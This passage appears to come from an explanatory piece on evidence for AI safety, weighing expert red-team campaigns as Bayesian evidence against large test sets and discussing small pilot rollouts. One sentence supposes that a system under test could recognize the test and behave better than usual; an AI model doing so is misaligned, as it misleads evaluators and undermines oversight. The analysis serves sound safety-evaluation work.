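For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other evidence, such as a campaign in which experts try hard to make the system do harm. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. That is about as much as 4,400 harmless outputs would shift them if unsafe systems did harm in 10 of every 10,000 outputs and acceptable ones in 5. Three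 independent failures would meet the threshold of 0.01.

Those success rates are illustrative and hard to measure. To estimate the 90%, the developer needs a reference system known to be capable of the harm, and the 10% is even harder to estimate. If the system being tested recognizes the test and behaves better than usual, a failed campaign is less reassuring than it looks. A campaign also measures what experts can provoke, which may be a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter the harm.

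Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use. A developer could give the looser setting to a small share of users and watch for complaints. Those users would bear the risk, and the developer might still learn little because the trial was too small. In a trial of 10,000 outputs a day, a harm that occurs once in a million outputs would appear about once every 100 days, and the developer would learn of it only if someone noticed and reported it.
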